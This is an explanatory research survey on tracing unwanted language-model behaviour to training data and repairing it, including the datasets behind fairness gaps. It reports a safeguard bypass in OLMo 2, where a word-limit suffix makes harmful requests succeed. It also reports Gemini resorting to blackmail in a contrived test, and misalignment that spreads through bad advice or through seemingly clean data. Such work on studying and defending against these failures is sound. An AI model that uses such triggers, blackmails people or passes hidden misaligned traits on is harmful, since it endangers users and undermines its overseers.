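OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, had also acquired a safety fault that nobody had planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, traced the fault to training data and compared three repairs in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026).

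The fault arose during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request in all 100 attempts, but it complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

This is a feature interaction. A word limit on a harmless request should produce no harmful answers, so the interaction contrast for this prompt is about 95 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 95 percentage points. Goodfire found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and a stronger effect in the 32-billion-parameter version.

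#### Ranking the preference pairs

To trace the fault, Goodfire had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. It kept the 150 that produced harmful answers only after DPO and only with the instruction. For each one, it took the answers from before and after DPO, ran both through the model from before DPO, and averaged the activations at one layer over each answer. Writing *a* for such an average, the behaviour vector is

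*b* = average over the 150 prompts of [*a*(answer after DPO) − *a*(answer before DPO)]

Each preference pair has a datapoint vector that represents what the pair teaches:

*d* = *a*(accepted answer) − *a*(rejected answer)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (*b* · *d*) / (length of *b* × length of *d*)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away from that behaviour. The calculation resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own answer.

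Goodfire scored all 378,000 pairs. In one of the top five (0.58), the prompt requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted answer is the poem and the rejected one is a refusal. In a pair at the other end of the ranking (−0.63), the accepted answer refuses to write exaggerated insults and the rejected one writes them. The dataset therefore rewarded opposite responses to similar requests. Its developers had collected answers from 20 language models and accepted whichever GPT-4o graded highest. A grader that rewards following instructions could plausibly give a higher grade to a harmful answer that meets every detail of the request.

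Adding *b* to the activations of the pre-DPO model made it comply more often with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but made little difference for plain harmful requests. This suggests that *b* is specific to the combination, but *b* may simply represent compliance, and plain requests may need a larger addition of *b*. Both answers in each subtraction respond to a prompt with a formatting instruction, so the instruction's own contribution should largely cancel out. Goodfire also ranked the pairs with a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers. Making the judge consider formatting instructions as well did not improve the results, which fits the explanation that *b* represents compliance.

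#### Three repairs and their costs

For each repair, Goodfire restarted from the pre-DPO model and repeated the preference training on changed data. The percentages below are relative reductions in the rate of harmful answers to the 120 test prompts.

| Change to the data | Share of pairs changed | Fall in harmful answers | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 8% | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
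| Swap accepted and rejected in the same pairs | 8% | 78% | The same, plus slightly worse mathematics |
| Drop four of the 20 source models | About 37% (estimate) | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

Swapping is a stronger change than removal. At the start of DPO, a swapped pair changes the weights as much as the original pair would have, but in the opposite direction, while a removed pair has no effect on them. Swapping suits pairs that are the wrong way round, but it does damage when the ranking selects a good pair by mistake, because the model then learns the opposite of what it should. Mathematics performance fell further as Goodfire swapped more pairs.

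The best-looking result, 84%, required a much larger change to the data. Goodfire dropped every pair in which either answer came from one of the four models. If the 20 models supplied answers equally often, this would have removed about 37% of pairs (1 − 16/20 × 15/19), or some 140,000, nearly five times as many as in the other two repairs. Goodfire also tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different four. The best set came from a variant that compared pairs with each of the 150 prompts separately. Choosing the best of four results makes the repair look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

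Goodfire compared its ranking with the toxicity judge and with LESS, a gradient-based method. Its ranking worked best when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when it removed the fewest pairs. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible might therefore prefer one of them.

Scoring the dataset cost about $30 in computing with Goodfire's method, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the behaviour vector, for which Goodfire generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the instruction, from two models. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge scored about 756,000 answers for its $500, so at the same price per answer, scoring the answers for the vector cost around $2,000. LESS shares this expense because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge does not. Goodfire's method becomes economical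 if developers already have prompts that show the fault, or if they generate far fewer answers.

#### The same fault in a newer dataset

Preference training on Dolci, the dataset for Olmo 3, also weakens safeguards. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a request for a thriller scene in which a character has illegally made a handgun fully automatic. The model refused before preference training and tried to comply afterwards. Bhalla's team, also at Goodfire, compared repairs on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing data can stop a model from learning to comply, but can't make it refuse more than the remaining data teach. The most consistent results came from changing the reward instead:

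new reward = old reward + λ × (strength of the refusal feature)

Here λ sets the weight given to the refusal feature. Increasing it made the models refuse harmful requests more often and kept most of the gains in general ability from preference training.

### Designing a retraining test

A fall in harmful answers after retraining doesn't by itself show that developers removed the right examples. The new run may have used less data, a different order or different random numbers. To isolate the choice of examples, developers compare the result with a control run from which they removed the same number of random examples:

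effect of the choice = rate after random removal − rate after targeted removal

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) followed this design with unusual care in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They ran every removal 12 times, once for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders.

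When the model was trained on all the bad advice, about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. The influence ranking was therefore informative, but a model with 40% misaligned answers is still useless. A retraining test can confirm an attribution even when the repair based on it fails. The result also shows that deleting bad examples can make a model worse if the remaining ones have more influence.

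Removing data also shortens training, but the results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. If the suspect examples are unusual in length or subject, it makes sense to choose control examples that match them. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly measure the effect of losing, for example, long or medical documents.

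All runs should start from the same checkpoint, saved before the model was trained on the suspect data. Ai2 (2026), which develops the Olmo models, notes that Goodfire could do this because the preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes are public. Using a different model to trace the fault is a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective for filtering Olmo's data than scores from Olmo itself.

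Goodfire also tested its repairs on different prompts from the ones it used for the ranking. It built its vector from prompts written by Grok 4 and ran the tests on requests from real users. But those requests all had the same format, with the instruction added at the end, and Goodfire checked other kinds of instruction on only ten prompts.

The same comparison should include general-ability tests, with tasks that the repair could plausibly damage. For a repair that increases refusals, harmless requests that sound dangerous are more informative than another mathematics test. Developers should also compare these results with those from the random-removal runs, since removing any 30,000 pairs might reduce ability somewhat.

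Finally, developers can put the removed examples back. If they caused the behaviour, it should return, and restoring half of them should usually have an intermediate effect. Restoring all of them recreates the original dataset, so this step also shows how much the result varies between training runs. A more demanding test adds the suspect examples to data that don't normally produce the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues came close to this by training on small selections of the bad advice. One 5% selection produced up to 60% misaligned answers, and another of the same size only 20%.

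### How many prompts and training runs?

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 120 test prompts before a repair and 10% after it. If each prompt gets one answer and we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/120 + 0.10 × 0.90/120) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The fall of 10 points is about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to pass the usual threshold of 1.96. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the error, because some prompts are difficult for either model and their difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

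This calculation describes two particular models and ignores variation between training runs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the harm rate between training runs, *r* the number of runs on each dataset and *m* the number of prompts. An approximate formula that includes both sources of error is

standard error = √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90)/*m* + 2*s*²/*r*]

The table assumes that *s* is 4 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure.

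| Runs on each dataset | Prompts | Standard error | Size of the 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, ignoring variation between runs | 120 | 4.6 points | 2.2 standard errors |
| One | 120 | 7.3 points | 1.4 standard errors |
| Five | 120 | 5.2 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| Five | 480 | 3.4 points | 2.9 standard errors |

With one run on each dataset, the apparent success could easily be due to chance. Five runs on each help, but the number of prompts is then the main limit.

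Sampling more answers from a model does not show what another training run would have produced. Goodfire's 100 answers to each of 120 prompts give 12,000 answers per model, which measure very precisely how that model behaves on those prompts, but not how results vary between training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, therefore treats the training run as the unit of analysis and does not count prompts or answers as separate runs.

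Variation between runs can be larger than the effects that developers want to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model gave results up to 7.7 percentage points apart, while the largest effect of changing the data or training recipe was 6.3 points. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 11 runs on each dataset, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. However, the model reasoned in the same language in every run, so developers need to estimate *s* for the particular behaviour they are measuring. Few do, because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

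If a test finds no statistically significant loss in mathematics after a repair, the repair may still have caused a loss that the test was too small to detect. Developers should therefore report the range of score changes that their data cannot rule out. If that range runs from a gain of one point to a loss of six, they don't yet know whether the repair is safe to use.

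## When the remaining examples teach the same behaviour

Developers sometimes delete the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, retrain the model and find its behaviour almost unchanged. The ranking may be wrong. Even if it is right, the remaining examples may be enough to produce the behaviour. Some may teach the same thing as the deleted ones, as when a second web page lists the same phone number, or thousands may each contribute too little to notice. The model may also have learned the behaviour in an earlier stage of training, so that almost any later data brings it out. Or the data may teach the model to act like an AI assistant in general, and the behaviour comes with that role.

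### How deletion can hide a correct ranking

Imagine that every training example adds a little support for a habit, and that the share of responses showing the habit depends on the total support *s*:

rate = 1 − e^(−*s*)

The rate rises quickly at first and then levels off near 100%. Suppose the whole dataset provides a support of 5, and half of that comes from the 10% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest.

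| Training data | Support | Rate of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | 99% |
| Everything except a random 10% | 4.5 | 99% |
| Everything except the top 10% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Only a random 10% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Only the top 10% | 2.5 | 92% |

The ranking in this invented case is very good, because the top examples provide five times as much support as a random selection of the same size. Yet deleting them lowers the rate by only 7 points more than deleting the random selection, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide that difference. Training on each small set by itself gives rates 53 points apart. When a behaviour has this much support, training on the top examples is a better test of the ranking than deleting them.

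### Filtering the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tested deletion on 25,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 7B. They trained from the model's midtraining checkpoint with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

They chose seven behaviours that had changed after fine-tuning: bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training examples with four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language-model judge that read every example. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% or 25%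 of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

Rosser and Lee found that, for most behaviours, targeted deletion worked no better than random deletion. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", but deleting 2,500 documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. For ethical frameworks, the probe seemed to work only because the retrained model had barely become an assistant. When they deleted more and more data in the order the judge suggested, the model's tendency to present both sides declined no faster than with random deletion.

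Refusal was the exception, because deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it. A model trained only on coding problems refused no more than before, and adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought refusals back. The deletion and restoration results are good evidence that particular examples teach refusal, and they fit Goodfire's success in reducing harmful answers by removing preference pairs.

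The coding-only model did pick up most of the other behaviours. It presented both sides of questions and leaned liberal, although coding problems contain no obvious lesson about politics. Bold formatting and validation of feelings appeared too, but less strongly. Rosser and Lee then stripped the bold markers from the training documents, but the model used bold text as often as before.

Their preferred explanation is that Olmo 3 already has an assistant character from midtraining, which included instruction-following and reasoning data, and that fine-tuning mostly brings this character out. To test this, they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", which is a common opening in its own reasoning. Most behaviours moved towards their fine-tuned levels, and some reached them. Refusal did not increase, and a gap remained for bold text and validation. The coding data also taught these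 three behaviours least well, so they probably depend more on the fine-tuning data. But deletion worked for only one of the three, so a behaviour can be new in fine-tuning and still be hard to filter out.

Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment from the checkpoint before midtraining, with four times as much training. Deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings. Earlier learning therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though deletion still did less than they had expected.

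### A test with known bad data

A failed deletion could also mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The advice made the model misaligned on other subjects too. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Examples deleted | Share of the bad advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
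|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Ranked by activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Ranked by a probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Ranked by a language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| All the bad advice, from its labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here. EK-FAC's advantage over random deletion is only 1.8 points, about one standard error for 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also deleted more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either the advice it missed was unusually influential or the two training runs differed by chance.

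This is a much easier problem than filtering Olmo 3's data, because half the examples were bad, they all came from one source, and a reader could recognise them. The test shows that the judge and the probe can find visibly bad advice, but they might still miss a coding answer that makes a model slightly more liberal.

### Objections to the Olmo 3 result

The most specific challenge comes from a commenter on the post, who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold text from the right data did reduce it in the model's answers. The commenter thought the original test had changed only the coding data, but the post describes removing every bold marker from the training data. In the replication, the midtrained model also used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original, possibly because the questions differed. The commenter warned that the replication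 might contain subtle errors, so the bold result remains unsettled.

The training run was also small, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers met a basic standard for a usable assistant answer, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model and 14.5% for the midtrained one. Many scores therefore partly measure how far the model has learned to act as an assistant. Deleting any large group of examples could slow that learning and lower the scores for several behaviours at once, which would make targeted and random deletion appear to have similar effects.

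The judge's instructions may also have weakened its rankings. The instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. This could help find a diffuse cause, but it is an odd way to search for documents that tell people their feelings are valid. Deleting every document that contains the phrase "feelings are valid" would be a simpler test.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

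Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem in the company's own models and a change to the training data that worked better than deleting examples. It examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: the model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and expresses negative emotion when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, with answers from several sources. The doubts and the blackmail persisted when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's dataset or from two other companies' models. The negative emotion declined with the new prompts, largely regardless of which model had written the answers.

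They then looked for the prompts responsible for the doubts and the blackmail. For 734 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the year. The reverse combination removed them. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the doubts remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts involving role-play.

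Deletion leaves the model without guidance on those prompts, and it can fall back on related behaviour learned from the remaining Gemini answers. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. Luo's team likewise found that rewriting answers changes behaviour more reliably than deleting them. Attribution methods that estimate the effect of removing a few examples are poorly suited to a trait that any large part of the data can teach, just as they miss a phone number that appears on several pages.

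The results are preliminary, and the researchers chose the groups of prompts by guesswork. The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the one about dates, because almost every group they tried affected blackmail. In one case, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the most extreme case of a spread-out signal, no example is visibly connected to the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can also pass between models this way, even when content filters have cleared the data. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature*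 in 2026.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud's team that helps to explain this: one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified derivation is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, let *J* be the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, one step changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The inner product of this step with δ is

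δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η × |*J*δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, so the guarantee no longer holds. But moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the trait will show in the student's answers. The argument also requires that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas many experiments give the teacher its trait through a system prompt.

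Ordinary prose can carry a trait as well. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had this teacher model paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They trained another copy of the model on the paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the preference. Preference rose by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences described dolphins as vicious or ugly, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. Only other models, not people, checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so subtle differences could remain.

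### Competing accounts of the mechanism

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the student learns a single direction in its activations. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, much like a persona vector. That shift has effects related to cats and other effects specific to the model, such as small changes in which numbers it chooses. Filtering removes the references to cats but not the model-specific effects, and a student that learns to imitate those effects acquires the direction along with its connection to cats. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't teach it a preference for cats.

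Two interventions support this account. Removing the direction from the teacher while it generated the data prevented nearly all of the transfer, and replacing the corresponding component in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Preferences for the four animals whose directions could not steer the original model did not transfer.

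Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a different result for teachers with a system prompt. A single direction trained on such a teacher's numbers did not transfer the preference, although one trained on numbers from a teacher steered with a direction did. Blank's team ran its main interventions on other models, which may explain the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on meaningful associations between animals and numbers, so at least some of the transfer probably depends on accidental connections in the network.

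How much this matters in practice is also disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and Blank's team found the same in three models. The effect also depended on context. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original 9%. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but many developers could still encounter it because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. OpenAI does not disclose the training method behind its fine-tuning service, which Gisler's team used. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers caution that favourite animals are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

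Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the Olmo 3 results, because models from other families generated the answers in that dataset. Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against it too, because its teacher and student models started from different weights.

### Detecting a trait that nobody can see

Hadley and Gultepe tried to find the hidden preference before training. The original model's activations on the numbers did not reveal it. Its gradients partly matched the right animal when the teacher had been steered, more clearly in one model than in the other. They did not match when the teacher had a system prompt. Even the partial match required a list of candidate animals, which a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have.

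Egan's team avoids that requirement by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The skills that the model learns differ between tasks, while the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. Let Δ be the average change in the weights and *S* a matrix of how the individual changes vary around it. The estimated trait direction is

*u* = *S*⁻¹Δ, rescaled to length 1

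When directions vary independently, this means dividing each average by its variance. Suppose a coding skill has an average of 10 and a variance of 25, while the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill then scores 0.4 and the trait 100, even though the trait is the smaller change.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, each time estimating the direction from the other nine. Removing the direction suppressed the animal preference with little effect on the tasks. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and the team tested it only on animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters.

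### When clean data make a behaviour conditional

If deletion fails, adding good examples may not be safer. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean, contrasting data can make a harmful behaviour conditional on some feature of the prompt. In one experiment, a model trained on problematic data alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the untrained model. With clean data added, the rate rose to 16% on prompts with the feature and stayed the same on ordinary prompts.

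Their explanation resembles a regression with two correlated causes. When all the problematic examples share both a task and an incidental feature, the model could link the behaviour to either one. Clean examples of the same task without the feature lead it to link the behaviour to the feature. An example's influence therefore depends on the rest of the dataset, so auditing each part in isolation can miss the problem.

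Developers who add counterexamples should therefore test the model on prompts that share the format, system prompt and other incidental features of the suspect data. It would also make sense to include those features in the counterexamples, so that the features no longer separate good examples from bad ones. Clarke and colleagues' explanation supports this precaution, but the precaution still needs to be tested as a repair.

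### Finding out what sustains the behaviour

Developers can distinguish the possible causes by combining several training runs. The table gives the results to expect in clear cases.

| Cause | Deleting more and more top-ranked examples | Training on an unrelated slice of the data | Testing an earlier checkpoint | Using another model family's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limited set of redundant examples | Little change at first, then a much larger fall than with random deletion | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent | Behaviour falls if the new answers lack it |
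| A weak signal from the model that wrote the data | About the same as random deletion | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Behaviour falls |
| Earlier learning | About the same as random deletion | Behaviour present | Behaviour present, perhaps only with a suitable prompt | Behaviour mostly remains |
| A general assistant character | Behaviour falls along with general ability as an assistant | Behaviour present | Behaviour appears when the model acts as an assistant | Behaviour mostly remains |

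It makes sense to start by deleting examples in increasing amounts, such as 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, with a random control for each. Developers should measure the behaviour at the end of training, because the induction heads in the Pythia models still formed, though late. They should also measure the model's general ability as an assistant, so they don't mistake a poorly trained model for a repaired one.

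If the behaviour survives the first deletion, developers can look for proxy data points, the remaining examples that now teach it. They score the remaining examples again using the retrained model and note which have gained influence. Suppose the harm rate is 40% when the training data includes both the deleted group (A) and the newly influential group (B), 39% with only A, 38% with only B and 12% with neither. The interaction contrast is 40 − 39 − 38 + 12 = −25 percentage points, because either group alone can sustain most of the harm. Developers also need to compare the fall to 12% with the effect of removing the same number of examples at random.

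If targeted and random deletion still give similar results, training on separate slices of the data, such as only coding problems or only conversations, is more informative than deleting more examples. If the behaviour appears in every slice, the next step is to test earlier checkpoints, ideally with a short opening that makes them respond like an assistant. The stage at which the behaviour arises varies between models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

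Developers should also record which model wrote each answer, and with what system prompt. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing that model directly for unwanted traits, which may reveal them even when nothing in the data it wrote looks suspicious. But the result is only a rough guide to how the student, the model trained on those answers, will behave. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the teachers expressed doubt about the date more often than their students did, but used blackmail less often.

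## Correcting bias without moving it to correlated features

Features can replace one another, just as training examples can. For example, when a bank deletes the ethnicity column, its model can use postcodes instead. To tell whether such a repair removed a bias or only moved it to another feature, developers need to measure how differently the model treats each group, whatever features it uses.

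### Measuring a gap between groups

*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines three common fairness measures. Statistical parity compares selection rates, the share of each group that receives a favourable decision. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, the share of deserving people in each group who receive one. Predictive parity compares how often favourable decisions turn out to be right in each group. Another common measure is the false positive rate, which differed between black and white defendants in the reoffending example.

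These measures can conflict even for a perfect model. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30 of 100 in another. A model that selects exactly those 90 people makes no errors in either group, but its selection rates differ by 30 percentage points.

Error rates also depend on which outcome is used as the label. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes medical models that predict future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick white patients because they are less likely to seek treatment, so a model can predict costs accurately and still miss black patients who need care. A model with 128 predictors identified more high-need patients, and more black patients, than one with 150, presumably because the extra predictors improved predictions of cost more than predictions of need.

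Attribution requires a gap with a useful gradient. A yes-or-no decision doesn't have one, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions at all. Developers can use the model's probability of a favourable decision, *p*, instead:

soft gap = average *p* in group 1 − average *p* in group 2

The gradient of the soft gap is the difference between the two average gradients, and it replaces ∇*B* in the influence function. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only deserving people. For a language model that screens job applications, *p* could be the probability that it recommends an interview, measured on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

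The soft gap can move differently from the gap in actual decisions. Raising an applicant's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision but barely changes the average. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.95 changes the average much more but leaves the decision the same. Developers therefore have to count the decisions again after retraining. They should also check each group's selection rate separately, because a repair that narrows the gap by 6 points may have raised the disadvantaged group's rate by 6 points, or lowered it by 3 points and the other group's by 9.

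### Tracing a gap to training examples

Most methods for tracing group gaps date from before 2025, and researchers tested them on small classifiers. Pradhan's team built a system called Gopher, which describes groups of training records by simple conditions such as "female and at least 45". It scores each group by its responsibility for the gap:

responsibility = (original gap − gap after removing the group and retraining) / original gap

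Retraining for every possible group would take too long, so Gopher estimates the second gap with influence functions. It then divides each group's responsibility by its share of the data, which favours small groups with large effects. The table shows some results that the team checked by retraining, with bias measured as the gap in selection rates.

| Task | Records removed | Share of data | Fall in the gap |
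|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, German bank customers | Women aged 45 or over | 5% | 55.2% |
| Credit risk, German bank customers | Men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their credit | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| Income above $50,000, US census | Divorced or separated women aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% |

Records can be responsible for a gap and still be accurate. The German records favoured older customers, most of whom were labelled "low risk", and the analysis does not show that those labels were false. Deleting these records may leave the model with less evidence about older people. Gopher can also search for edits that narrow the gap. Changing the first group into men under 45 narrowed it by 42%. This helps identify the columns involved, but using it as a repair would replace real customers with fictional ones.

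The census data have a known fault because they record household income for married people, most of whom are men. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, almost eliminates the gap, but this group was not in Gopher's top three. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for large groups. By their formula, though, the married group should score about 2, while the top-ranked group, which makes up 7.9% of the data and accounts for 12% of the gap, scores about 1.5. Poor influence estimates are a likelier reason, since they greatly understated the real effects on this neural network.

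*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects a model's accuracy on each group. It then averages these effects with weights that grow exponentially with the group's loss, so the groups on which the model does worst count most. For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the weights are 27% and 73%. D3M removes every example whose weighted average is negative. A variant that doesn't need group labels looks for test examples that depend on unusual training data and treats them as a group.

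| Task | Ordinary training | D3M with group labels for validation data | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from photographs | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Hair colour from photographs | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Type of bird | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst group. On the age task, D3M beat the usual remedy, balancing the groups, and removed 2.4 times fewer examples. The results without labels are impressive, but Jain and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution, because one could always define a group as exactly the model's mistakes. The variant without labels works when the neglected group's accuracy depends on different training examples from everyone else's.

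Reweighting keeps all the data. *FairIF* (2022) uses influence functions to find example weights that equalise performance between groups, and needs sensitive-attribute labels only for the validation set. *IFFair* (2025) sets weights to reduce the difference in influence between groups. In tests on two networks and seven datasets, it balanced fairness against accuracy better than earlier methods that adjust the data before training.

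A gap can also arise because a feature means different things in different groups. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. If bright students in the majority study finance and bright students in a minority study mathematics, a model that looks for finance students will overlook the minority's best. The quantity they search for is

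disparity = |average importance of a feature in a subgroup − its average importance overall|

In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences mattered much more for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training set. Training a separate model for them lowered their false positive rate by 7.5% and raised accuracy by 7%. Dropping the number of prior offences for everyone reduced the unfairness moderately but noticeably hurt performance. The separate model looks like the better repair, though assigning people to models by race and sex may be illegal. The subgroup's false positive rate had also been only about 1% above average, so the separate model may have left it below average.

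### Tests on language models

Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has revealed more about how group gaps develop than about which examples cause them. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) followed gender bias in the open Pythia models using sentences about people's occupations. The bias could emerge suddenly and did not always track ordinary performance. Stopping the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model early improved the paper's fairness measure by 92.5% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. Developers can also use a sudden rise in bias to decide which stretch of the training data to search first for the cause.

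Training on data written by models can widen gender gaps. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports equal opportunity gaps by profession for a language model trained first on human-written data and then on synthetic data in five rounds. The sign of each gap shows which gender it favours.

| Profession | Before this training | Human data | Synthetic, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
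| Attorney | −0.1 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 |
| Interior designer | −15.0 | −30.1 | −38.2 | −37.0 | −31.8 |
| Model | 26.7 | 6.6 | 24.3 | 33.5 | −21.7 |
| Dietitian | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The gap for attorneys was already about 20 points after training on human data, so removing the synthetic data would not eliminate it. Averaging over professions would be misleading because positive and negative gaps partly cancel. The gap for models varies so widely between rounds that it probably reflects chance more than a trend.

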